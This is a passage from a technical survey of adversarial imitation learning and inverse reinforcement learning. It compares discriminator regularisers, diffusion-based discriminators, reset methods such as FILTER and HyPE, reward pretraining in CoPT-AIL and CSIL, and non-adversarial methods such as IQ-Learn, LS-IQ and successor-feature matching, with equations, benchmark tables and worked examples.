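Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, were about as good as the gradient penalty. On the four easiest robots, agents did very well with no regulariser, despite using a replay buffer. This contradicts Blondé and colleagues, who found the penalty necessary on the same robots. In a later version of their paper, they reply that dropout and weight decay also make the discriminator smoother. That is a reasonable explanation for those two, but it does not explain the runs without a regulariser, which probably succeeded because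 the discriminator learned slowly. Its best learning rate in those runs was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow learning is itself a form of regularisation.

### Human demonstrations

AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, and $-\log(1-D)$ worked best with human ones. Human demonstrations also needed a smaller discriminator, a lower learning rate and more regularisation. The best regulariser was a loss that treats some of the learner's samples as expert-like instead of labelling them all as wrong. Giving the discriminator actions usually helped, but with human demonstrations it did better without them.

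Human demonstrators pause to think and may act differently in the same state, which gives a discriminator more quirks to overfit. They also decided when the task was finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The learner may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which would explain why the expert's actions were unhelpful. Matching the expert exactly may be impossible in this setting. Orsini and colleagues suggest that the Jensen-Shannon divergence works better because it is always finite, unlike the reverse KL divergence behind AIRL's reward.

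Two human tasks are too few to separate the effect of human behaviour from that of mismatched episode lengths. Still, the comparison shows that a method tuned on demonstrations from a trained agent may not be the best one for demonstrations from people.

### Newer tests of the advice on regularisers

Chirra and colleagues used the regulariser settings from Orsini and colleagues on three small arcade games. The table gives average returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The last column shows results for the reward formula that Chirra and colleagues found through a language-model search.

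| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

For GAIL, the best regulariser in the robot study was the worst on games, where using none worked best. The settings came from continuous control and might need retuning for games. The discovered reward still worked well with spectral normalisation, so the choice of regulariser depends on the reward formula as well as the task. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) supports the older advice. It reports that spectral normalisation seemed to improve stability and performance, but does not test this rigorously.

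Smoothness is also the wrong goal for some tasks. A car is either on the road or off it, and a tiny change in position can turn a near miss into a collision. Adding a gradient penalty to *DecompGAIL*'s discriminator slightly improved the realism of speeds and accelerations, but reduced realism overall because the discriminator became worse at detecting collisions and cars leaving the road.

A discriminator can also be too weak. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. They used several stabilising measures, such as freezing the discriminator whenever its accuracy on learner samples exceeded 75%. Training was stable, but the agent mostly drifted to the centre and played badly. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output $D$ moved from 0.50 to 0.52. Smaller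 distances correctly scored higher, but under GAIL's formula this difference changes the reward by only 0.04 per step.

They warn that the discriminator may instead have told the expert and the learner apart by the size of their commands. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the learner's were at its limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator that fully used this difference would almost always be right, but this one's reported accuracy was only 55–60%. The stabilising measures may have left it too weak to penalise even an obvious fault.

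### Diffusion models as discriminators

A more expressive discriminator might give a better signal without overfitting. A diffusion model learns what a dataset looks like by adding random noise to samples and training a network to predict that noise. The prediction error tends to be small for inputs that resemble the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DiffAIL*, turn this error into a discriminator:

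$$D(x,\epsilon,t)=\exp\big(-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\ t)\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\phi$ is the network's prediction, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of $x$ remains at noise level $t$. An error of 0.1 gives $D=0.90$ and an error of 2 gives $D=0.14$. Training uses GAIL's objective, which lowers the error on expert pairs and raises it on the learner's. The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$ averaged over the noise levels.

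With one demonstration and five random seeds, the returns were:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,402 | 4,463 | 4,228 | 6,717 |
| GAIL | 2,916 | 4,383 | 4,530 | 1,943 |
| DiffAIL | 3,382 | 5,362 | 5,143 | 6,292 |

These figures are the best performance at any point in training, so they overstate how well each method would do in practice, where a user without the true reward could not tell which moment was best. GAIL's low score on Walker also suggests that the baseline was not tuned, because Orsini and colleagues found that an ordinary discriminator can do very well on all four of these robots. DiffAIL beat the expert by about 20% on two robots, but a higher return does not mean that it matched the expert's behavior more closely.

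Under this formula, the best $D$ is 0.5 when the learner matches the expert, which requires a prediction error of $\log 2\approx0.69$ on the expert's own data. At that point, training no longer minimizes the network's error in predicting the noise, so the network is not an accurate model of the expert.

Diffusion-reward adversarial imitation learning (DRAIL) avoids this by giving the network a label, "expert" or "learner", and comparing the two errors:

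$$D(x)=\sigma\big(\text{error with the learner label}-\text{error with the expert label}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Errors of 0.9 and 0.2 give $D=0.67$, and equal errors give 0.5 however small they are. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapts DRAIL to pairs of successive states, citing earlier evidence that its reward is more robust and that it overfits the demonstrations less than an ordinary discriminator.

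*SD2AIL* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to produce synthetic expert demonstrations, which give the discriminator more training data. The resulting reward had a stronger linear correlation with the true reward.

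## How can the number of trials in the environment be cut?

Training the reward and the policy together removes the need to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem repeatedly. But the learner still has to explore to find out which actions earn reward, which is why GAIL needed tens of millions of steps on simulated robots.

### One hard search remains

Suppose an episode consists of 20 left-or-right choices in a binary tree, with a reward at only one of the $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ leaves. A learner that doesn't use the demonstrations while training its policy may have to try every leaf. An algorithm with an inner loop repeats this search whenever the reward moves to a new leaf, and joint training still has to do it at least once. Ren and colleagues point out that even if the adversary started with the true reward and never changed it, a GAIL-style learner would be doing ordinary reinforcement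 learning on that reward.

Searching for the optimal policy takes even more trials when the reward keeps changing. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, every candidate reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at one other leaf. The learner searches for the leaf with the reward of 2. When the learner finds it, the adversary moves the 2 to a different leaf, so the expert scores 1, the learner scores 0, and the search starts again. A learner that only tried to do as well as the expert could go to the expert's leaf and stay there. The paper's convergence proof requires only that the learner do as well as the expert, so searching for the optimum wastes trials.

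The tree is a worst case. A discriminator that scores every state would reward the first correct turn, and the learner could then find the path one turn at a time. The search takes many trials mainly when the rewards are sparse.

### Resets to the expert's states

Swamy, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the search by starting training episodes at states from the demonstrations. The simplest version works backwards from the end of the episode:

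```
repeat
    update the reward so that the expert outscores the past policies
    for h = T, T−1, ..., 1
        place the learner in a state the expert visited at step h
        try an action, then follow the policy already learned for later steps
        train the policy for step h on the results
```

In the tree, the learner first practises the expert's last choice, where two trials show which turn leads to the reward. It then starts one choice earlier, with the last one already learned, and again needs two trials. Working back to the root takes 40 trials instead of up to a million. In general, the number of trials per reward update grows polynomially with the episode length $T$, whereas without resets it can grow exponentially. (Cloning would solve this particular tree with no trials at all. Practice is useful when the demonstrations are too few, or the environment too random, for cloning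 to work.)

The disadvantage is that the learner practises in states it may not be able to reach by itself, so with an error of $\varepsilon$ per step on the expert's states, the bound on the imitation gap grows like $T^2\varepsilon$, as it does for cloning. The practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore starts some episodes from demonstrated states and the rest from the normal starting state.

FILTER learned faster than earlier IRL methods on simulated robots, including a four-legged robot that had to find its way through a maze. However, Ren and colleagues report that the strongest maze runs also used expert data in the policy updates, which the FILTER paper does not mention explicitly. When they tested FILTER without this addition on a large maze, it earned no reward.

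Resets also require a simulator that can start from any state, because nobody can put a household robot back into the middle of a pour thousands of times. But FILTER can use demonstrations that don't include the expert's actions, an advantage over behavioral cloning.

The theory behind FILTER assumes that the learner could in principle copy the expert everywhere. This often fails because a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. A humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues dropped the assumption in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025). They proved that resets to expert states still avoid quadratic error growth if, for every candidate reward, the learner's available policies include good enough local improvements at those states.

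When that condition fails, they recommend adding reset states from other recordings, such as imperfect attempts by the same robot. The best policy the learner can carry out may pass through those states but not the expert's. In their control and locomotion experiments, resetting to this wider set of states worked better than resetting to expert states alone when the recordings covered the states such a policy visits. The extra recordings affect only where practice begins, so the reward still comes from the expert.

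### Expert data in the policy updates

Ren and colleagues' algorithm, HyPE, gets a similar benefit without resets by training the value estimates on a mixture of the learner's steps and the expert's. Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reuses old steps, but its policy updates use only the learner's own. In the tree, a demonstration contains the step that reaches the reward, so training can propagate that reward back along the expert's path before the learner has reached it. The learner can then use those estimates to choose the correct first turn.

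With $K$ reward updates and $M$ policy updates for each of them, the bound on the imitation gap is, up to a constant in the first term,

$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt M}+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_r}{K},$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_r$ is the reward player's regret, as before. If $M$ grows like $T^2$, the first term grows only in proportion to $T$. This guarantee needs stronger assumptions than the one for resets. The class of value functions must be able to represent the result of every update, and the environment must have a structure that limits how hard it is to explore.

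Ren and colleagues compared HyPE with FILTER, cloning and a well-tuned adversarial method on four simulated robots. Each method had 64 demonstrations. The environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. HyPE reached expert performance in fewer steps than the other methods, and its lead was larger on the harder robots. FILTER may have done worse because it uses the expert's states but not the expert's actions. With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the adversarial methods that do not learn a model of the environment.

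The large maze was harder. HyPE alone made some progress but did worse than cloning, and beat it only when combined with resets. The test used a public dataset of nearly a million steps as demonstrations, so the result applies to settings with few trials but plenty of recorded data.

### Why a cloned policy soon deteriorates

A more obvious way to save trials is to start from a cloned policy, but Orsini and colleagues found that this helped very little. The initial reward comes from an untrained network and can undo the cloning. Suppose that, in a single state, the expert picks the first of two actions with probability 0.8 and the cloned policy picks it with probability 0.7, but the initial reward happens to be 2 higher for the second action. A common policy update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\eta$ the step size, and rescales the results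 to sum to 1. With $\eta=1$, one update lowers the probability of the first action from 0.7 to 0.24. The learner then needs new trials to relearn what cloning had taught it.

An untrained value network can do the same damage even when the reward is correct. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes such steep early drops when researchers fine-tune cloned robot policies on ordinary task rewards.

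Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separated the two sources of error. Let $\pi_1$ and $r_1$ be the initial policy and reward, and $r$ the true reward. Their first result covers small problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $N$ demonstrations and rewards between 0 and 1. After $K$ rounds, the imitation gap is at most

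$$\frac{\Delta}{K}+\frac{1}{\eta K}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_1)\Big]+\frac{\eta T^3}{2}+\text{sampling error},$$

$$\Delta=\big[J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi_1,r)\big]-\big[J(\pi_E,r_1)-J(\pi_1,r_1)\big].$$

The reward error $\Delta$ is the error in the expert's lead over the initial policy, as measured by the initial reward. The second term, the policy error, measures how far the initial policy is from the expert. Cloning reduces this error, and with a suitable step size the second and third terms together then shrink like $T^2\sqrt{SA/(KN)}$. But cloning does not correct a random initial reward, so $\Delta$ can stay large.

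Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward error is the main problem. Their bound supports this only for the first few rounds, because $\Delta$ is at most $2T$ and its contribution shrinks like $1/K$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20-step episodes and 100,000 demonstrations, the reward error adds at most 0.4 to the bound after 100 rounds, while the policy terms add about 2.5 and the sampling error about 1.3, ignoring constants and logarithms. In this example, the reward error can be the largest of the three only in the first two rounds. The bound is consistent with an early drop in performance, but it does not explain why the benefit of cloning would be lost permanently.

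### Using the cloned policy as the first reward

Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, takes the initial reward from the same cloned policy:

$$r_1(s,a)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a|s).$$

For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi_E$ is the true reward after shaping, and shaping does not change the differences in $\Delta$. The initial reward therefore only has to approximate $\log\pi_E$ rather than the true reward, and cloning already estimates $\log\pi_E$.

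Substituting both logarithms into $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}\,\|\,\pi_E)\Big].$$

In the two-action example, the random reward has an error of 0.34 and the cloned reward an error of 0.05. One policy update with the cloned reward raises the probability of the first action from 0.7 to 0.84, slightly above the expert's 0.8. After that, CoPT-AIL trains the reward adversarially, as other methods do, so later updates can correct the overshoot.

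The first term in the formula is small if cloning has worked, because it compares the policies on the expert's states. The second compares them on the states that the cloned policy visits, where the demonstrations may give little guidance. To bound it, the proof uses a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the cloned policy and the expert visit any state at a given step. The theorem then limits the reward error's contribution to about

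$$\frac{C\,SA\,T^2}{KN}.$$

In the numerical example above, this is $0.016\,C$, which is much smaller than 0.4 if $C$ is close to 1. But if the expert falls off a cliff once in 10,000 episodes and the cloned policy once in 10, $C$ is at least 1,000 and the new bound is worse than the old one. Xu and colleagues argue that compounding errors hardly affect the pretrained reward, because it scores one state-action pair at a time. However, these errors can still weaken the bound in their theorem by increasing $C$.

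They also prove that the complete bound improves on an earlier one for adversarial imitation without pretraining, if $N$ is at least about $C\,T\sqrt{SA/K}$. Their algorithm finds the best reward against the current policy in every round, whereas the earlier algorithm takes a gradient step, and this difference accounts for part of the improvement independently of pretraining.

The experimental evidence for the method is stronger. On eight simulated control tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as every other method tested, including FILTER and HyPE. On four of the tasks, it came close to the expert with significantly fewer steps. Adversarial training that started from a cloned policy but not a cloned reward was about as slow as training from scratch and was unstable on two tasks. Adding the cloned reward made training faster and more stable, which is direct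 evidence that the initial reward matters. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

Xu and colleagues also measured $\Delta$ per time step on six of the tasks:

| Task | Cloned reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 1.51 | 56.76 |
| Walker Run | 1.49 | 52.44 |
| Hopper Hop | 0.63 | 35.21 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.84 | 7.30 |
| Finger Spin | 1.93 | 27.66 |
| Cartpole Swingup | −10.77 | 2.69 |

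These differences are so large partly because of scale. The true rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 56.76 must come almost entirely from large outputs of the untrained network. On Cartpole Swingup, the cloned reward greatly overstates the expert's lead. A negative $\Delta$ lowers the bound, so this error need not slow learning, and CoPT-AIL did well on that task.

### Keeping the cloned reward fixed

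Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, had already turned a cloned policy into a reward, but they never update it. Their method, CSIL, uses

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

where $p$ is the uniform policy and $\alpha$ sets the scale. They call this reward coherent because the cloned policy is already soft-optimal for it. They also initialise the value estimates to agree with it, so the first policy updates have no reason to undo the cloning. There is no discriminator to train and no moving target.

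According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, a reward of the form $\log\pi$ contains no more information than the cloned policy itself. CSIL adds an assumption about unfamiliar states. Watson and colleagues designed the policy network to output a uniform distribution over actions far from the demonstrations, which makes the reward zero there. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and, in a demonstrated state, the cloned policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.95 and the only other action 0.05. The expert's action earns 0.64 and the other earns −2.30, while every action in an unfamiliar state earns 0. A learner that drifts away from the demonstrations can therefore earn more by coming back. An ordinary network could give wrong actions a high probability in unfamiliar states, and so reward the learner for staying there.

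Training on this reward with an entropy bonus of matching strength would leave the cloned policy unchanged. CSIL can instead penalise departures from the cloned policy, with a separately chosen weight. The learner can then choose an action that is less likely under the cloned policy if it leads back to familiar states.

CSIL is simpler than CoPT-AIL and avoids adversarial instability, but further trials in the environment cannot correct its reward. If the demonstrations include a bad habit or cloning copies them incorrectly, the error stays in the reward. CoPT-AIL can correct a poor initial reward, but this brings back the discriminator and its problems. Xu and colleagues did not include CSIL in their comparison, so it is unclear how much the later reward updates help.

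Scherer and colleagues used CSIL to fine-tune pi-0.5, a robot-control model with billions of parameters that predicts ten actions at a time. Updating the whole model by reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so they froze it and trained a small policy alongside it. The robot executes the average of the two policies' actions. More commonly, the small policy learns a correction to the large one, but this gave a poor reward. A cloned correction mostly reflects the large model's errors, so its probabilities do not distinguish expert behaviour well.

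The combined system matched or improved on pi-0.5 in all six simulated manipulation tasks and succeeded at least 90% of the time in five of them. It also outperformed reinforcement learning trained with a sparse reward of −1 per step until success. On a real robot, it learned a manipulation task with less than 30 minutes of interaction. These results are strong for so few real trials, but the system used information beyond the demonstrations. In simulation, a success signal ended each episode, and the small policy had to start from a large model that could already do part of the task.

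### Practising in a learned model

The learner can also practise in a model of the environment that it has learned from data. A model can start from any state, so it makes resets possible even for a physical robot. HyPER, the second algorithm from Ren and colleagues, fits a model to a mixture of expert and learner steps. It then trains the policy inside that model, with resets to the expert's states. HyPER uses the real environment only to test the current policy, and these tests supply new data for the model and the reward.

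An inaccurate model can teach the learner behaviour that fails in reality. With $\epsilon_\pi$ as the average error of the policy training and $\epsilon_M$ as that of the model, measured by KL divergence, the bound on the imitation gap is

$$\big(\epsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\epsilon_M}\big)\,T^2+\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_r}{K}.$$

For a 100-step episode with rewards between −1 and 1, the gap is at most 200. A model error of one millionth adds 20 to the bound. Real models are far less accurate than that, so the bound is of little use for choosing a model, and the evidence for HyPER comes from experiments.

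On the four simulated robots, Ren and colleagues ran HyPER for 150,000 real steps and the other interactive methods for a million, and HyPER performed about as well as HyPE or better. In the large maze, HyPER outperformed cloning without needing any real resets, and it reached cloning's level with about a tenth of the real steps that HyPE needed with resets. Training started with the end of the route, and the starting points then moved gradually backwards, as in the tree.

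Using a learned model to save trials depends on having enough data to train it. For the maze, the model was trained in advance on 80,000 recorded steps, because smaller samples barely covered some corners. On the simulated robots, HyPER did poorly with only five demonstrations, which was attributed to an inaccurate model. Recordings of other tasks could help, since a robot that does several jobs in one kitchen can use the same model for all of them and learn a separate reward for each.

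## Can the adversary, or the whole loop, be removed?

Joint training still updates a reward and a policy against each other. But the soft-optimality equations link a policy, its soft values and its reward, so a method can learn one of them and calculate the rest. Several newer methods use this link to remove the policy optimisation, the separate reward, the adversary or the whole loop.

### A discriminator that contains the next policy

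Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed the reinforcement-learning step. Their method, ASAF, starts from the trajectory-level discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues, which compares a modelled expert density $e^{r_\theta(\tau)}/Z$ with the learner's density. ASAF replaces the model with a second, trainable policy $\tilde\pi$:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\prod_t\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)+\prod_t\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

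The transition probabilities cancel, even in a random environment, because they are the same for both policies. No partition function has to be estimated, because a policy's action probabilities already sum to 1. Training minimises the usual classification loss, which is lowest when $\tilde\pi$ is the expert's policy. The learner then copies $\tilde\pi$, collects new trajectories and repeats the process.

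In the one-state example, the expert picks the first action with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.5. The best discriminator outputs 0.615 for that action, and solving $\tilde\pi/(\tilde\pi+0.5)=0.615$ gives $\tilde\pi=0.8$. The next policy therefore matches the expert, whereas a learner that fully optimised GAIL's reward would overshoot to a probability of 1.

With ten demonstrations on small control tasks, ASAF quickly reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL and AIRL sometimes improved and then got worse. On simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, training on whole trajectories worked poorly, so Barde and colleagues split them into short windows or single steps. With 25 demonstrations, the single-step version performed well on every robot. It assumes that the learner visits each state as often as the expert does, which is false until the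 learner has succeeded.

Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting (ASAF) argues that its single-step version avoids compounding errors because it also trains on the learner's own samples. The gradient gives reason to doubt this. Each round starts with $\tilde\pi=\pi$, so $D$ is one half everywhere. The learner's samples then contribute nothing to the expected gradient, which is exactly half that of behavioural cloning. Later steps in the round differ from cloning, but the loss still doesn't credit an action for leading back to familiar states. Consistent with this, cloning and ASAF both beat GAIL and AIRL in a bomb-laying game with 150 demonstrations.

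ASAF also does not learn a separate reward. The function inside its discriminator is $\log\tilde\pi$, which contains no more information than the policy, and Barde and colleagues leave learning a transferable reward to future work.

### Replacing the reward with a value function

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, went the other way and removed the explicit reward. Their method, ValueDICE, minimises the reverse KL divergence, which has the dual form

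$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)=\min_x\ \log\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[x(s,a)],$$

with occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. At the minimum, $-x$ is the log-ratio that AIRL uses as a reward, up to a constant. The second average normally requires fresh samples from the learner. ValueDICE avoids them by writing $x$ as a difference of values, $x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]$, with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$. Along a trajectory these differences cancel in pairs, as potentials do in reward shaping, and the average becomes $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$. Only the demonstrations and the starting states are left, so the method can in principle run without any trials.

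It is still adversarial, since $\nu$ minimises the objective and the policy maximises it. The logarithm outside the average also biases estimates from small batches, as *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) describes. If $x$ is 0 or 5 with equal probability, the true value of the first term is 4.31, but batches of two give 3.41 on average. The next-state expectation inside the exponential adds a second bias unless transitions are deterministic.

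In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (2021), Sun, Mahajan and colleagues add that ValueDICE mixes in replay samples when demonstrations are few, which changes the matching problem. They also point out that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds in training. According to *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), the assumption is that samples come strictly from a stationary distribution over states and actions. In that paper's HalfCheetah tests, ValueDICE's success depended on which algorithm had trained the expert, and ValueDICE sometimes failed altogether.

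The advantage over cloning is also uncertain. *Rethinking ValueDice* (2022) reports that the cloning baseline in ValueDICE's code performed very poorly because the policy's mean and covariance shared hidden layers. Comparing another method with that baseline exaggerates the method's advantage over cloning.

### IQ-Learn: one function for both

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, made the adversary unnecessary as well, at least in theory. Fix a policy $\pi$ and define its soft state value as $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)]$. The Bellman equation, which usually computes values from rewards, can be solved for the reward:

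$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

For a fixed policy, each reward has exactly one $Q$ and each $Q$ exactly one reward, so a search over rewards can become a search over $Q$. (*RIZE* (2025) writes the same mapping with an adjustable weight on the entropy term.)

Substitute this reward into the regularised IRL objective. The learner's part is its expected reward plus entropy. Since $Q-\log\pi$ averages to $V^\pi$ under the learner's actions, this part is a sum of terms $\gamma^t\big(V^\pi(s_t)-\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$, and everything cancels except $V^\pi(s_0)$. The objective becomes

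$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big]-\psi(r),$$

again with occupancy measures that sum to 1. For any fixed $Q$, the best policy is the soft-optimal one, with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Inserting it leaves a single maximisation over $Q$, and Garg and colleagues proved that the result is concave. With a squared penalty on the reward, the method maximises

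$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[r_Q-\frac{1}{4\alpha}r_Q^2\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],\qquad r_Q=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$

This corresponds to a $\chi^2$ divergence between the occupancy measures. (Strictly, the next-state value is an expectation, and using the observed next state inside the square adds noise in random environments.)

Without the penalty on $r_Q$, the objective reduces to behavioural cloning. On the expert's occupancy measure, $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ also averages to $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, so the unpenalised objective is the average of $Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi(a|s)$. The dynamics enter only through the penalty, which ties the value of each state to the value of the next.

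With discrete actions, IQ-Learn trains one network. Continuous actions make the log-sum intractable, so the method also trains a policy with SAC to approximate the soft-optimal one, and the loop partly returns. Garg and colleagues report these returns with one demonstration:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,533 | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 |
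| HalfCheetah | 5,098 | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 |
| Walker | 5,275 | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 |
| Ant | 4,700 | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 |
| Humanoid | 5,313 | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 |

On three Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached three to seven times the normalised score of SQIL, a simpler method that gives a reward of 1 for every expert step and 0 for every learner step.

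After training, the reward is $r(s,a,s')=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. In the two-room flat with a reward of 1 per kitchen step and a discount factor of 0.9, the soft values are 12.41 for the hall and 13.41 for the kitchen. Staying in the kitchen has $Q=13.07$, so its reward is $13.07-0.9\times13.41=1$, which matches the true reward. Walking from the hall to the kitchen has $Q=12.07$, so its reward is 0.

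If the kitchen door is locked, "move" leaves the agent in the hall, and the same formula gives a reward of $12.07-0.9\times12.41=0.9$. A new agent would receive 0.9 each time it pushed at the locked door, and it would push at 71% of steps, exactly as often as the old agent chose the kitchen. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, and suggest fitting a separate reward model afterwards.

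### What LS-IQ repaired

The published theory of IQ-Learn penalises the reward only on expert samples. Its code for continuous control penalised it on learner samples too, because training was otherwise unstable. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) works out what this change does.

If the penalty covers only expert samples, the best reward is $2\alpha(1-\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, which has no lower limit. For an action that the learner takes 50% of the time and the expert 0.1%, it is $-998\alpha$. If a penalty of strength $c$ covers both sources equally, the best reward is

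$$r^*(s,a)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The policy then minimises a bounded $\chi^2$ divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner.

Completing the square shows that, apart from the entropy term, this objective is ordinary value learning with fixed labels of $1/c$ for each expert step and $-1/c$ for each learner step. IQ-Learn is therefore much closer to SQIL than its derivation suggests. The fixed labels also bound the values, and Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the learning targets to these known bounds to keep them from exploding.

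IQ-Learn also gave the absorbing state at the end of an episode a value of zero, the same error that Discriminator-Actor-Critic had corrected for GAIL. LS-IQ calculates the value instead. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the absorbing state is worth −200 for a learner that falls over and +200 for an expert whose episode ends. In a toy task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, the learner reached the goal consistently only with the corrected rule.

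LS-IQ sets the value of every expert step to the maximum, $1/\big((1-\gamma)c\big)$, instead of learning it from the next step. This change helped the most but has the weakest theoretical basis. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that it is justified only intuitively and biases the method towards expert data. With 1 to 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn, SQIL and GAIL on simulated robots. It did nearly as well when a second model had to infer the expert's actions from successive states.

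For reward learning, however, the change is harmful. If every expert step has the same value, the reward recovered from those values is the same along the whole demonstration, so it cannot show whether the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen or to walk towards it.

### Matching features without training an adversary

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, returned to the linear reward of Ho, Gupta and Ermon's feature matching, with weights $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. That earlier method relied on hand-chosen features. Successor-feature matching (SFM) learns the features during training, along with a network $\psi(s,a)$ that predicts the discounted feature totals after each action. The value of an action under the current reward is then a dot product:

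$$Q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\big).$$

This approach needs no discriminator or separate value network, but its reward still changes with the learner's behavior, as an adversary's would. In the flat, the kitchen's reward is negative while the learner's kitchen total exceeds the expert's and positive once it falls below. With the features fixed, a small policy step on this reward is exactly a step downhill on $\tfrac12\lVert\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\rVert^2$. Both updates reduce this same function, so they don't cycle as adversarial updates can, as long as the steps are small.

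Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten simulated control tasks with a single demonstration that contained states but no actions. Over ten random seeds and a million steps per run, its mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors', including that of IQ-Learn, which received the actions. SFM needed no gradient penalty, and it kept nearly all of its performance with a weaker reinforcement-learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse. All episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the comparison avoids the bias that arises when episodes end early. Jain and colleagues wrote two of the adversarial baselines themselves, because one had no official code and the other needed a state-only version.

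SFM's results depend on the features. Features trained to predict the next state worked best, while random ones worked only on a four-legged robot. SFM also does not solve the exploration problem, and it ends training without a reward, because the reward weights are zero when the totals match.

### Limiting how far the reward moves

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, keep an explicit reward and try to make its training stable. They build on maximum-likelihood IRL, in which a single policy improvement follows each reward update, and borrow the trust-region idea that TRPO applies to policies. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, up to a constant, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, and $\epsilon$ the largest change in the reward at any state-action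 pair. Their theorem states that

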